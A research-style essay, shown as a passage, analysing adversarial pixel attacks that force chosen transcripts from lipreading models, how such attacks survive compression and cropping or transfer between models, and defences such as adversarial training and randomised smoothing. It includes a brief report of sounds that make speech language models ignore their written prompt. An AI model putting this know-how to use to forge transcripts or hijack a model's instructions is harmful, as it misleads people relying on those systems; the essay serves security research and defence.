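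An experimenter could settle the question for silent video by finding the smallest successful perturbation for many pairs of clips and targets, and comparing its size with the number of visemes that differ between the clip and the target. The targets should have equal lengths, since longer text needs more distortion anyway. My guess is that similarity reduces the necessary change but rarely determines whether an attack is possible.

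### An exact sentence, one changed word, or a keyword

Sometimes an attacker needs to control only part of the transcript. It may be enough to change "place red by A one soon" to "place red by A nine soon", or just to make "nine" appear somewhere. These goals need different loss functions and constrain the model's output to different degrees.

To change one word, the attacker can use the ordinary CTC loss with the edited sentence as the target. The model already outputs most of that sentence, so the attack has less to change. Choosing one of the nine other digits takes about 3 bits, compared with 16 for choosing a whole sentence. The other five words must stay the same, and a pixel change that favours "nine" can affect them through the recurrent layers. However, the model already scores those words above the alternatives, so they can tolerate some disturbance. If LipNet misreads another word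 on the clean clip, the attacker has to decide whether to correct it or keep the error in the target.

A transcript with one changed word is also the hardest forgery to catch. Five of the six words still match the speaker's lips, and if the change is from B to P, even a skilled lipreader watching the clip couldn't show that the transcript was wrong.

To force a keyword, the attacker can raise the combined probability of all texts that contain it. This seems much easier, because the keyword can appear in any position and with any surrounding words. In GRID, however, the grammar allows "nine" only as the fifth word, so a model that keeps to the grammar can output it in only one position. The other five words can vary freely, but a random GRID sentence contains "nine" 10% of the time, so experimenters have to account for chance matches.

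No published attack on lipreading compares these goals, but an attack on image captioning offers an analogy. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Show-and-Fool, which alters a photograph so that the Show-and-Tell network gives it a chosen caption or one containing chosen keywords. Show-and-Tell writes its captions one word at a time. Each experiment used 1,000 photographs, and an exact-caption attack succeeded only if every word matched.

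| Goal of Show-and-Fool | Success rate | Mean L2 distortion in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact caption | 95.8% | 2.213 |
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.589 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.363 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.626 |

Forcing one keyword took 28% less distortion than forcing an exact caption, but forcing three keywords surprisingly took 19% more. The extra distortion must come largely from the search, because an attacker could force the same three keywords by choosing a caption that contains them and using the exact-caption method.

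Chen and colleagues describe a problem, keyword collision, that could contribute. In their method, a keyword's loss is low if it is the top choice, or close to it, at any position. If "dog" and "cat" are the two leading candidates for the second word, both have a low loss, but only one can appear there. They reduced the problem by ignoring a position for other keywords once one had taken it. The attack also has no fixed target sentence, so the words that the network conditions on keep changing as it runs.

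In lipreading, a looser goal doesn't necessarily lead to a smaller perturbation. An attacker who wants "nine" anywhere in the transcript may do better by picking a few complete sentences that contain it, targeting each one separately, and keeping the smallest perturbation that works.

The high success rates are an imperfect guide to which transcripts an attacker can force. Chen and colleagues took every target caption from the network's own output on another photograph, so that each target was one the network could generate. They argued that it couldn't generate a sentence in the passive voice, for instance, if its training data contained none. They didn't test such targets, so their experiment, like the all-grammatical targets on GRID, doesn't show whether an attacker can force sentences unlike those in the training data.

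They also tested whether an attack on an image classifier would carry over to captions. They altered photographs to fool Inception v3, the type of network that Show-and-Tell uses to process images, and both attack methods succeeded every time. When they gave the altered photographs to Show-and-Tell, a word related to the target label appeared in only 22.4% of captions with one method and 34.5% with the other. Attacking the classifier alone was therefore a poor substitute for attacking the complete system. Photographs aren't video and Show-and-Tell doesn't use CTC, but the result is a reason not to assume that a perturbation that makes a word classifier output a chosen word would also put that word in a sentence model's transcript.

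### How an average can hide the word that matters

Suppose the target is "place red by A nine soon" and the attacker cares only about the digit. One attack always gets the digit wrong and the other five words right. Another produces the exact sentence in five clips out of six and gets every word wrong in the sixth. Both have an average WER of about 17%, although the first never produces the right digit and the second does so in 83% of clips.

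The partially targeted criterion of Ma and colleagues would give the first attack a success rate of 100% and the second only 83%, so the useless first attack would look better. Counting only exact matches would rank the two correctly but can be too strict for an attacker who doesn't mind an error in the adverb. A success rate for each of the six positions, alongside the rate expected by chance, would be more informative.

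The problem is worse for an attack that changes a single word. If the speaker says "place red by A one soon", LipNet transcribes it correctly, and the attacker wants "nine" in place of "one", the unmodified clip already has a WER of 17% against the target and would count as a partial success. An experimenter should count such an attack as successful only if the new word appears and the other five stay the same.

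## Does the attack change when the model writes with an attention or language-model decoder?

LipNet scores every frame of a clip, and CTC turns the scores into text. Most current lipreaders write one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. An attacker who has the weights can still compute pixel gradients and take small steps within a budget, but the loss and the ways an attack can fail are different.

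### How current lipreaders differ from LipNet

LipNet's developers trained the whole network on transcribed clips. Today, developers usually first train the encoder, which turns video into features, on untranscribed clips. AV-HuBERT, an encoder that many systems reuse, learned from the match between sound and lip movements in 1,759 hours of such video. Adding a decoder then takes far less transcribed material. Buitrago, Gálvez and Hernando (2026), in *Improving Audiovisual Speech Recognition through Synthetic Visual Data Augmentation*, attached six Transformer layers to the released AV-HuBERT encoder and trained them to output pieces of Spanish and Catalan words.

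Other systems use a large language model as the decoder. A small network called a projector converts the video features into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words, and the language model continues from them as it would from a written prompt. *SLAM-LLM* (2026) describes a simple system of this type with public weights. *Diffusion Large Language Models for Visual Speech Recognition* (Yeo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares several others with its own system, DLLM-VSR, on LRS3, the corpus of TED talks.

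| System | Video encoder | Decoder | Transcribed video | WER on LRS3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-HuBERT (2022) | AV-HuBERT | Transformer | 433 hours | 28.6% |
| SLAM-LLM (2026) | AV-HuBERT | Vicuna-7B | 433 hours | 28.3% |
| AV-HuBERT with Qwen (2026) | AV-HuBERT | Qwen2.5-7B | 433 hours | 24.9% |
| DLLM-VSR (2026) | USR 2.0 | Dream-7B | 433 hours | 19.4% |
| Auto-AVSR (2023) | Conformer | Transformer | 3,448 hours | 19.1% |

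In Yeo and colleagues' comparison, a 2024 system trained on 100,000 hours of transcribed video had the lowest error rate, 12.8%, without using a large language model. A large language model seems to partly make up for a shortage of transcribed video.

### The loss for an attention decoder

For a target with tokens t₁ to t_n, where the last token is the marker that ends the text, the attacker minimises

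L = −Σ_j ln P(t_j | x + δ, t₁, …, t_(j−1))

Each term is the cross-entropy of one target token. To compute it, the attacker gives the decoder the target's earlier tokens, even where the model would have written different ones. This is called teacher forcing, and developers also use it to train decoders. One forward pass gives all the terms, and backpropagation carries the gradients through the decoder and the encoder to the pixels.

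In normal use, the model has to continue from its own output, so a low loss doesn't guarantee the target. Suppose the target is "place red at C zero again" and each word is one token, which makes seven tokens with the end marker. Two attacks produce these probabilities:

| | First word | Each of the other six tokens | Total loss | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.45 (0.50 for "lay") | 0.99 | 0.86 | Starts with "lay" |
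| Attack B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.56 | Exact target |

Attack A has the lower loss but fails. Its score for "red" is calculated as if the model had already written "place". But the model writes "lay" and predicts the next word from that, and the loss doesn't measure which words are likely after "lay".

A total loss below ln 2, or about 0.69, guarantees that greedy decoding produces the target, because the whole target then has a probability above one half, and so does every token in it. Attack B shows that an attack can succeed without meeting this threshold. An attacker can therefore reduce distortion by running the real decoder every few steps and stopping when the target appears.

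An early mistake doesn't always ruin the rest of the transcript. Yeo and colleagues show a case in which left-to-right decoding turned "science fiction" into "sage vision" and then got the remaining twelve words right. In *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*, Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020) aimed an audio perturbation at three tokens near the start of a sentence. The model output "any game christian out priasant and it was beautiful", recovering by the end. An attacker who gets the first token wrong may therefore miss only a word or two of the target transcript, but a fully targeted attack has still failed.

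In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) attacked Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser with an attention decoder. The usual attack had trouble, and the first token was particularly hard to push towards the target, so they gave it twice the weight of any other token in the loss. They don't explain why the first token is harder to change. One possible reason is that the preceding target words make later tokens more likely, as "OK" does for "Google" whatever the recording contains, while the first token has no words before it.

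DLLM-VSR can fill in tokens in any order. It starts with every position masked, fills in each position where its confidence exceeds 0.9 (or the most confident one, if none does), and uses those tokens as context for the rest. The first word is therefore no longer a special weak point that an attacker can exploit. If the model's confidence in every target token exceeds 0.9 while all positions are still masked, it writes the whole target in one step.

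However, DLLM-VSR also predicts the number of tokens from the video and tries only lengths within three tokens of its prediction. To produce a transcript much longer or shorter than the spoken sentence, the attacker would have to shift this prediction as well. The length predictor is a small neural network, so the attacker can compute its gradients too.

### What joint scoring adds

Some models have both a CTC output and an attention decoder on top of one encoder. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AD-AVSR*, credit this combination, along with a newer encoder design, with a significant improvement in audio-visual recognition. When such a model also uses both parts to choose its transcript, it looks for the text Y with the highest value of

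λ ln P_CTC(Y | x) + (1 − λ) ln P_att(Y | x)

where λ sets the weight of the CTC output. The attacker can minimise the same mixture of the two losses. The target now has to fit into the available frames, a limit that a pure attention decoder doesn't have.

An attack that fools only the attention decoder or only the CTC output may fail. Suppose the attention decoder makes the target 18 times as probable as the true sentence, while the CTC output makes the true sentence a million times as probable as the target. With λ at 0.1, the target scores higher, because 0.9 × ln 18 is 2.6 and 0.1 × ln 1,000,000 is 1.4. With λ at 0.5, the true sentence scores higher, because the attention term falls to 1.4 and the CTC term rises to 6.9.

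Kürzinger and colleagues found less protection than this example might suggest. They attacked a recogniser of TED talks with perturbations computed from its attention decoder alone. The WER was 89.1% when the model used only that decoder and 89.9% when it gave both parts equal weight. But the attack was untargeted, and it altered the features computed from the sound rather than the sound itself. An attacker can ruin a transcript without making the two parts agree on the same wrong text, but forging one requires much closer agreement.

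Attacking both parts at once worked less well on two test sentences, where the share of wrong characters fell from 54.3% to 34.8% and from 50.0% to 31.8%. This is likely because the attack averaged two sign patterns, so the changes cancelled wherever the patterns disagreed. Adding the losses first and then taking the sign of the combined gradient would use the full budget everywhere.

Because both parts read the same features, an attacker could also ignore the decoders and work on the encoder E. Given a clip x_t of someone really saying the target, the attacker would minimise

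‖E(x + δ) − E(x_t)‖²

*Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) attacks only the encoder of language models that process sound. This approach could suit lipreading because several systems share the AV-HuBERT encoder, so one perturbation might affect them all. However, further training changes the encoder and could stop the attack from working.

### Exact sentences on audio models

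Attention decoders don't prevent exact control of speech recognisers. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used the cross-entropy loss above to attack Lingvo, a recogniser with an attention decoder, in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. They took 1,000 recordings from the audiobook corpus LibriSpeech and chose 1,000 other transcripts from it as targets. Every attack produced its target exactly, whereas Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

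Qin and colleagues made the task easier in two ways. They matched each target to the length of the original, because they considered it unrealistic and overly challenging to turn ten words into twenty, and they took all the targets from audiobooks, the material on which Lingvo had trained. Their perturbation limit also differs from a pixel budget. The attack first used a shrinking cap on the size of its changes, then removed the cap and hid the changes beneath louder sounds of similar pitch. Listeners judged altered and clean recordings to be identical 76% of the time, compared with 85% for two copies of the same clean recording.

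Olivier and Raj's results on Whisper are less uniform. They attacked 17 LibriSpeech recordings, with up to 2,000 steps for each and a single target, "OK Google, browse to evil.com". The table gives their success rates as counts. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the L2 norm of the speech with that of the perturbation, so a higher ratio means a fainter perturbation.

| Whisper size | English-only: exact matches | Mean ratio | Multilingual: exact matches | Mean ratio |
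|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16 of 17 | 41.3 dB | 14 of 17 | 36.6 dB |
| Base | 17 of 17 | 38.7 dB | 13 of 17 | 35.1 dB |
| Small | 14 of 17 | 40.0 dB | 9 of 17 | 32.0 dB |
| Medium | 13 of 17 | 40.5 dB | 11 of 17 | 29.5 dB |
| Large | – | – | 14 of 17 | 26.6 dB |

With so few recordings, the difference between 9 and 14 matches could easily be chance. The difference in distortion is clearer. The two medium models are the same size, but the multilingual one needed a perturbation about 3.5 times as large. Olivier and Raj suggest that multilingual training may offer some protection. They also say they counted an attack as successful only above 30 dB, which can't be right for the medium and large multilingual models, whose averages are below 30 dB.

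No newer white-box study seems to test whether an attacker can make Whisper output an exact sentence. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) tries to make several sizes of Whisper output short voice commands, such as "call my wife", but without access to the models' weights. Much other work since 2022 pursues easier goals. To get an empty transcript, for instance, an attacker only needs the attention decoder to write the end marker first. *Muting Whisper* (2024) does this with one short sound that works on many recordings, and *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) makes the sound less audible in attacks on the smaller models. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) aims for a chosen meaning. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) only tries to cause errors, using recordings that people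 still transcribed with a WER of 5.47%.

### Fluent targets and odd targets

A decoder that strongly favors common word sequences might help an attacker who wants a fluent sentence and hinder one who wants an odd sentence. No published attack on a lipreader appears to test this hypothesis.

The small language model in LipNet's beam search can already make an unlikely target transcript harder to produce, and a large one could make it harder still. If a speaker says "we met on Monday" and the language model assigns "we met on Sunday" the same probability, an attacker who wants "Sunday" only has to outweigh the visual evidence for "Monday". To get "we met on sundial", the pixel changes would also have to outweigh the low probability the language model assigns to that phrase.

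The language model doesn't favour the attacker's sentence merely for being fluent, because the spoken sentence is usually fluent too. The attacker benefits if the model has learned to rely more on language and less on the lips, since there is then less visual evidence to overcome. Common phrases also help once the decoder has output their first words. After "once upon a", the attacker barely needs to change the pixels to get "time", but getting "table" would be harder than usual.

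*From Hype to Insight* (2025) suggests that language-model decoders owe their gains mainly to better language modelling rather than better use of lip movements. A comparison by Yeo and colleagues fits this. Adding Llama 2 to AV-HuBERT lowered the WER on LRS3 from 28.6% to 25.4%, but only from 51.7% to 51.6% on WildVSR, a test set unlike the training clips. Their own decoder, with the same encoder, lowered the WER on WildVSR to 46.1%, so the pattern doesn't hold for every language model.

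DLLM-VSR still makes errors such as "harvested" for "harvest", where both versions are fluent and plausibly match the lip movements. Changes like these are probably the easiest for an attacker to force.

The effect could be stronger in a system that first predicts speech sounds from the video and then has a language model turn them into text. *Phoneme-Level Visual Speech Recognition via Point-Visual Fusion and Language Model Reconstruction* (2025) describes such a system and trains its language model on sounds with deliberate errors, so that it learns to repair them. If an attacker forced most of the sounds of a fluent target, the language model might repair the rest. It might also change an odd target into something more ordinary.

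The audio attacks don't settle the question, because Qin and colleagues used only audiobook sentences and Olivier and Raj used only one target. An example in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) is suggestive at best. Under attack, Whisper's transcript of a sentence about a walk in the park contained "have fun watching people?" three times. The transcript as a whole was nonsense, but its words were ordinary English.

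### Language models that take in sound or video

A perturbation can also interfere with the instructions given to a general-purpose language model. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) reports success rates above 95% for sounds that silence a model or make it ignore its written prompt and perform another task. Neither goal requires the attacker to choose a transcript. A lipreader with a language-model decoder might be vulnerable to similar attacks, although training it only to transcribe may remove its ability to perform other tasks.

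Studies of pixel attacks on multimodal language models have had mixed results. *Multifaceted Evaluation of Audio-Visual Capability for MLLMs* (2025) found that audio-visual language models resisted these attacks much better than CAV-MAE, an older audio-visual model. But the attacks left the sound unaltered, so the models could still use it to answer correctly. Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that attacks on images reduced the performance of undefended models to almost zero, which makes it hard to argue that a language model protects a system whose image encoder is vulnerable. Randomly changing the image before processing restored much of the performance, at least against attackers who couldn't inspect the model. Neither study measured how well an attacker could control a transcript.

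No white-box attack on AV-HuBERT, Auto-AVSR or a lipreader with a language-model decoder appears to have been published. Developers have released weights for all three kinds of model, so access isn't the obstacle. Computation probably isn't either. Olivier and Raj's attack took about 25 minutes per recording on the medium Whisper model, which has 769 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to parameter count, a lipreader with a seven-billion-parameter decoder would need about four hours per clip on the same graphics card.

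An experimenter could test the language hypothesis at the same time by giving each clip two targets, a fluent sentence and the same words shuffled, and finding the smallest perturbation that forces each one. Repeating this with a small Transformer decoder and a large language model on the same frozen encoder would isolate the decoder's effect. If the hypothesis is right, shuffling the words should increase the required perturbation more for the large language model.

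## What must hold for an attack to work outside the experiment, and what stops it?

An experimenter can give a perturbed clip directly to the network as an array of decimal numbers, but an attacker usually has to supply a video. The operator's software decodes the video, finds the face and crops out the mouth before running the network, and any of these steps can weaken or erase the perturbation. The attacker also needs the target model's weights, or at least those of a closely related model.

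### From the attacker's computer to the mouth crop

Video files normally store pixel values as whole numbers, so saving a clip rounds the attack's changes. If the attack raises a pixel from 120 by 0.3 grey levels, the file stores 120 and the change is lost. A change of 0.6 becomes a change of 1. The sign methods lose little because they can change every pixel by whole levels. An attack that searches for the smallest perturbation can lose more, since most of its changes may be below half a level. It can then work on the unrounded values in memory but fail once someone saves the clip.

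The attacker can get around rounding by changing fewer pixels by larger amounts. Raising 30% of the pixels by one level has the same total effect as raising all of them by 0.3 of a level, if their gradients are equally large. These changes survive rounding, but their L2 norm is about 1.8 times as large.

Compression is harder to plan for. A typical video codec predicts each block of a frame from its surroundings or from another frame, describes the remaining error as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. If the perturbation raises a strength from 21 to 24 and the codec rounds to multiples of 10, the codec stores 20 either way. Codecs usually round fine patterns most heavily because viewers notice them least. Where little moves, the codec may copy a block from the previous frame, discarding whatever the attacker added to the new one. Common formats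 also store a brightness value for every pixel but only one colour sample for every four. For a LipNet crop taken straight from the frame, that leaves 7,500 independent numbers instead of 15,000.

Results from audio attacks suggest that such losses matter. In *SoK*, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) surveyed attacks on speech and speaker recognition. They expected even MP3 compression to discard part of a perturbation. Among the attacks whose recordings still sounded clean, they found only one that worked over a telephone line, and it couldn't produce a chosen transcript.

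| Step | What can destroy the perturbation | Can the attacker compute gradients through it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Changes below half a level vanish | Only by ignoring the rounding in the backward pass |
| Compression | Fine patterns and colour detail vanish | Approximately, with a smooth imitation of the codec |
| Face detection | The software finds no face, or a different one | Partly, because choosing one face is a sudden jump |
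| Alignment | A shifted crop blends neighbouring pixels | Yes, while the landmark positions stay fixed |
| Resizing | Opposite changes average out | Yes, exactly |
| Cropping | Changes outside the mouth area vanish | Yes, and their gradient is zero |

Resizing and alignment act like a smoothing filter, and an attacker can prepare for them in the same way. Suppose the software halves the width and height, so that each crop pixel is the average of four frame pixels. If the attacker has changed each of those four by 4 levels, up or down independently, the average typically changes by only 2. An attacker who computes gradients through the resizing step changes all four in the same direction, so the average changes by the full 4.

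Face detection is harder for the attacker to handle. Some landmark finders use decision trees, whose output changes in jumps, so they provide no useful gradient. The perturbation may also move the landmarks that determine the crop. If the crop lands half a pixel to the right of where the attacker expected, interpolation averages horizontally neighbouring changes of +4 and −4 to zero. The attacker can hold the landmarks fixed while computing gradients, average the loss over several small shifts, and run the real detector every few steps to check the crop's position. If the detector finds no face, the system produces no transcript, which may suit someone who only wants to protect a conversation but defeats an attacker trying to forge a transcript.

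Converting the crop to greyscale can also erase small colour changes made by the attacker. With the usual weights, blue contributes about 11% of the brightness, so raising a blue value by 4 changes the grey value by less than half a level, and rounding removes the change.

None of these steps makes an attack impossible for someone who has the operator's code and settings. An upload site that recompresses every video with its own settings is a bigger obstacle, because the attacker needs a perturbation that works across a range of settings, which will probably require a larger budget. No published paper on attacking lipreading models appears to report how many target sentences the model still outputs after the video is compressed with a realistic codec and the face is detected again.

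### Editing a file, a stream or a scene

Editing a stored file suits the attacker best because the whole clip is available, there is time for thousands of optimization steps, and the attacker can test the result on the complete processing chain before handing it over. The attacker still needs a chance to replace the file before the model transcribes it.

Altering a live stream is much harder than altering a file. At 25 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 40 milliseconds, while Carlini and Wagner's audio attack needed minutes per recording. LipNet also processes clips in both directions, so the effect of changing one frame depends on later frames that the camera hasn't recorded yet. If the operator tolerates a delay, the attacker can hold the stream back and treat it as a file. Otherwise the attacker needs a universal perturbation, a pattern computed in advance that works on any clip.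 *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) cites an earlier attack of this kind on real-time video classifiers. A universal perturbation that forces a chosen sentence would have to override whatever the speaker says, which is a far stronger requirement than making a classifier misidentify a clip.

The third possibility is to change what the camera records instead of editing the video. The nearest physical evidence comes from Pony, Naeh and Mannor's experiments, although they concern models that recognise actions such as ironing or juggling. Their attack adds the same colour offset to every pixel in a frame and varies the offset from frame to frame, so the picture flickers. The attacker chooses only 270 numbers for a 90-frame clip. The loss penalises both large offsets and sudden changes between frames, since a slow drift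 in the light is harder to notice than a flash.

They first tested the flicker digitally on I3D, a classifier for 400 kinds of action, leaving out videos that it already misclassified. A pattern computed for a single video always made I3D misclassify it, with an average change of about 1% of the brightness range, or 2.6 grey levels. One universal pattern for all videos succeeded on 93.0% of them but needed an average change of 15.5%, or about 40 levels. When the pattern could start at any frame, which matters in a real room, the success rate was 83.1% at about 46 levels.

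Part of that effect comes from flicker in general. With the same cap on the offsets, switching randomly between the lowest and highest values fooled I3D on 48.0% of videos. Pony and colleagues also tested patterns made for one model on a second model. In the best case, the pattern fooled the second model on 74.6% of videos, but random flicker fooled that same model on about 55% to 58%.

For the physical demonstration, Pony and colleagues controlled a coloured LED bulb over Wi-Fi. They set its resting brightness to about half the maximum, so that the pattern could raise or lower it, and calibrated the colours to the camera. In one recording, the probability of "ironing" fell and that of "drawing" rose once the flicker had filled the classifier's 90-frame buffer. For that attack they had recorded the scene beforehand. The universal version needed no such recording, but people could see the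 light flickering. They present these recordings as demonstrations and give no success rate.

A lamp would give an attacker only crude control over the transcript. On a LipNet clip, the attacker could set 225 values instead of 1,125,000, and couldn't change the lips and cheek separately. If the pixel gradients in a crop were equally large and had unrelated signs, a uniform change would have about a seventieth of the effect of choosing the direction for each pixel. Neighbouring gradients are probably related, so the reduction may be smaller. But a lipreading system that evens out the brightness of each crop would remove most of the flicker.

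Apparently no one has published a test of flickering light, projected patterns, make-up or a replayed screen on a lipreading model, either to force a chosen sentence or just to garble the transcript. An experimenter could start with garbling, the easier goal, using a lamp, a stationary speaker and GRID sentences, and compare the computed flicker with random flicker of the same strength.

### Attacks without the weights

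With white-box access, an attacker can compute the gradient in one forward and one backward pass. Without it, the crudest way to estimate the gradient is to change one pixel value at a time and observe the output, which takes 1,125,001 runs for a LipNet clip. Better estimators exist, but for speech recognition Abdullah and colleagues still put the number at hundreds of thousands of queries per recording. An operator can notice or charge for that many queries. Many services also return only the text, which often stays the same after a tiny change and in that case gives no information about the gradient.

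An attacker might instead compute the perturbation on a different model, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real one. Abdullah and colleagues tested transfer under conditions that seem very favourable. They trained copies of DeepSpeech on the same recordings with the same settings, varying only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They took 98 recordings that all the models transcribed correctly and used Carlini and Wagner's attack to aim for 11 phrases, such as "open the door". This produced 17,243 altered recordings that worked on the model they were made for. On the other copies, none produced its target or even put it among the ten most probable transcripts. A second attack method produced 239,968 more, with the same result.

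They then trained models with identical seeds, and transfer still failed. They attribute this to tiny, unpredictable differences in how graphics cards carry out the calculations, which cause training to produce slightly different weights.

In their appendix, 6.5% of the faint perturbations and 40% of the strong ones transferred when the target was the transcript the model already considered second most likely. For the third most likely transcript, the rates were 3.0% and 31%. Changing "B" to "P" in a GRID sentence is often an attack of this kind, so a forger who needs only that change might succeed without the model's weights more often than the zero transfer rate for arbitrary phrases suggests.

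*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that the perturbations had been fitted too closely to one model. Its experiment used perturbations built to withstand random noise, hid them in two-second song clips, and tested the results on a commercial Microsoft recogniser through its programming interface. For "turn off the light", 87 of the 92 recordings that worked on DeepSpeech also worked on Microsoft's recogniser, and for "open the front door" 13 of 59 did. But a success meant only that the phrase was among the five best transcripts. The perturbations were also loud, typically more than half as strong as the song (a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB). Five of the ten phrases didn't transfer at all, and "turn off the light" never worked on two later versions of DeepSpeech.

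Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) offered a more convincing revision in *Watch What You Pretrain For*. They studied recognisers with self-supervised pretraining, in which a network first learns from recordings without transcripts. They optimised each perturbation for 10,000 steps on the summed loss of two such models, and used a third model to decide which version to keep. The perturbations were much fainter, at about 30 dB. They tested 85 altered recordings on 12 other recognisers and scored each output as one minus its WER against the target.

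The score ranged from 50% to 81% on six recognisers trained on the same kind of audiobook speech. It was about 20% on two trained on other collections, and between 6% and 8% on four without self-supervised pretraining. Olivier and colleagues conclude that this pretraining makes different networks develop similar internal features, so a perturbation that exploits one network's features also works on another network.

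These scores measure the share of correct words, not of correct sentences, so even the best one doesn't show that an attacker can reliably control a whole sentence. If word errors were independent, an attack that scored 81% would produce a ten-word target exactly only about 12% of the time.

The most recent evidence concerns private models that developers make by fine-tuning a public one, that is, training it further. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, computed perturbations on four public speech recognisers and applied them to fine-tuned versions in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The perturbations raised the fine-tuned models' average WER from 16.4% to 92.6%, although the attacker had never used those models. Abdullah and colleagues had suspected this exception in 2020, reasoning that fine-tuning doesn't change a model much. However, Nafez and colleagues tested only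 untargeted attacks, not ones that aim for a chosen transcript.

Wen and colleagues describe a method that adds noise during the attack so that the perturbation doesn't depend on fine details of the surrogate. Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, steered perturbations towards basic acoustic features and reported better transfer across three modern recognisers. In 2024, though, *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* still called transfer between recognisers an unresolved issue.

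Some optimised attacks do transfer between speech recognisers, contrary to earlier claims. They may still fail to transfer between models trained from scratch, such as LipNet, which resembles DeepSpeech in its recurrent layers and CTC output. Many newer lipreaders instead share the AV-HuBERT encoder, which was trained with self-supervision and has public weights. If lipreading behaves like speech recognition, keeping a fine-tuned version private would do little to prevent garbled transcripts and might not prevent forged ones. Nobody appears to have tested whether attacks that produce a chosen sentence transfer between lipreading models.

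### Cleaning the input

FATALRead's abstract reports success against defences that transform the video, but experiments on speech show more clearly what such defences can do. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) tried rounding, smoothing and reducing the sampling rate. On a classifier of single spoken commands, rounding cut the success rate of one targeted attack from 84% to 2.1%. On DeepSpeech, rounding also removed much of the transcription error caused by attack, but it made the transcripts of clean recordings somewhat worse.

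Yang, Li and colleagues then made the attack account for the transformation, and the protected model became vulnerable again. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) had warned of this and recommended transformations that are random and have no usable gradient. Randomness makes the search slower and noisier, but the attacker can average the loss over many random draws. When the transformation has no usable gradient, an approximate one is often enough.

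Even an attacker who hasn't prepared for the defence may get through. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) found that defensive transformations became less effective the further one attack pushed the model past the point where its answer changed. Nafez and colleagues tested two modern defences on a Portuguese version of Whisper, using perturbations that took neither into account. Without protection, the attack raised the WER from 12.5% to 83.6%. A speech denoiser lowered this only to 62.5%. A diffusion model, which adds noise to the recording and then reconstructs clean speech, lowered it to 54.4% but raised the WER on untouched recordings to 29.4%.

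In lipreading, a filter strong enough to erase the attacker's changes could also erase the evidence for the true sentence, because two words may differ only by a slight movement of the lips.

### Training on attacked clips

Adversarial training changes the weights instead of the input. At each training step, the developer attacks the current model and then adjusts the weights so that it still gives the correct transcript:

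minimise over the weights the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), with δ inside the budget

Here y is the true text. If each attack takes ten steps, every round of training needs about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. The loss of accuracy on clean clips may be a bigger drawback, and Abdullah and colleagues doubted in 2020 that operators of speech services would accept it.

In experiments by Nafez and colleagues, ordinary adversarial training reduced the average WER under attacks computed for the public model from 92.6% to 42.8%, but raised the WER on clean recordings from 16.4% to 20.3%. Their method, TransferBreaker, trains partly on perturbations computed for the public model. It also keeps the internal features of an attacked recording close to those that the public model computes for the clean one. With TransferBreaker, the WER was 27.8% under attack and 18.9% on clean recordings.

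That result depends heavily on what the attacker has. The table shows the WER of models trained with TransferBreaker.

| What the attacker has | Whisper, Polish | Whisper, Portuguese | Wav2Vec2, Polish | Wav2Vec2, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model only | 24.2% | 21.7% | 24.8% | 32.7% |
| A surrogate trained with the same defence on other data | 44.1% | 44.7% | 40.7% | 48.9% |
| A surrogate trained with the same defence and data | 48.6% | 49.1% | 45.2% | 53.4% |
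| The private model's weights | 57.5% | 58.3% | 54.5% | 61.0% |

Against an attacker who has the model's weights, ordinary adversarial training performed within one percentage point of the other method in every column. Neither method comes close to stopping such an attacker from ruining a transcript.

Adversarial training may protect better against a chosen sentence than against random errors. Replacing every word of a sentence produces a WER of at least 100% against the true text, so if the average is 58% and clips are of equal length, at most about 58% of them could have had their transcripts completely replaced. This limit holds only if the attack in the experiment was nearly as strong as possible, and it doesn't apply to forgeries that change one word. Nafez and colleagues note that complete protection against all errors would also rule out targeted attacks, but they don't claim to provide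 it.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing is attractive because it comes with a proof. The operator adds random noise to every pixel, runs the model on many noisy copies of the clip and outputs the most common answer. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has a probability p above one half, no perturbation can change it as long as its L2 norm stays below

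R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A whole transcript can count as one answer.

For a clip of LipNet's size, the guarantee covers only very small perturbations. If the noise has a standard deviation of 8 grey levels and 99% of the noisy copies agree, the limit R on the perturbation's L2 norm is about 18.6. An attacker reaches that limit by changing 346 of the 1,125,000 pixel values by one level each. A perturbation that changes every value by the full budget of 4 levels has an L2 norm of about 4,243, more than 200 times the limit. Covering it at the same agreement would require noise with a standard deviation of about 1,800 levels, while pixel values range only from 0 to 255.

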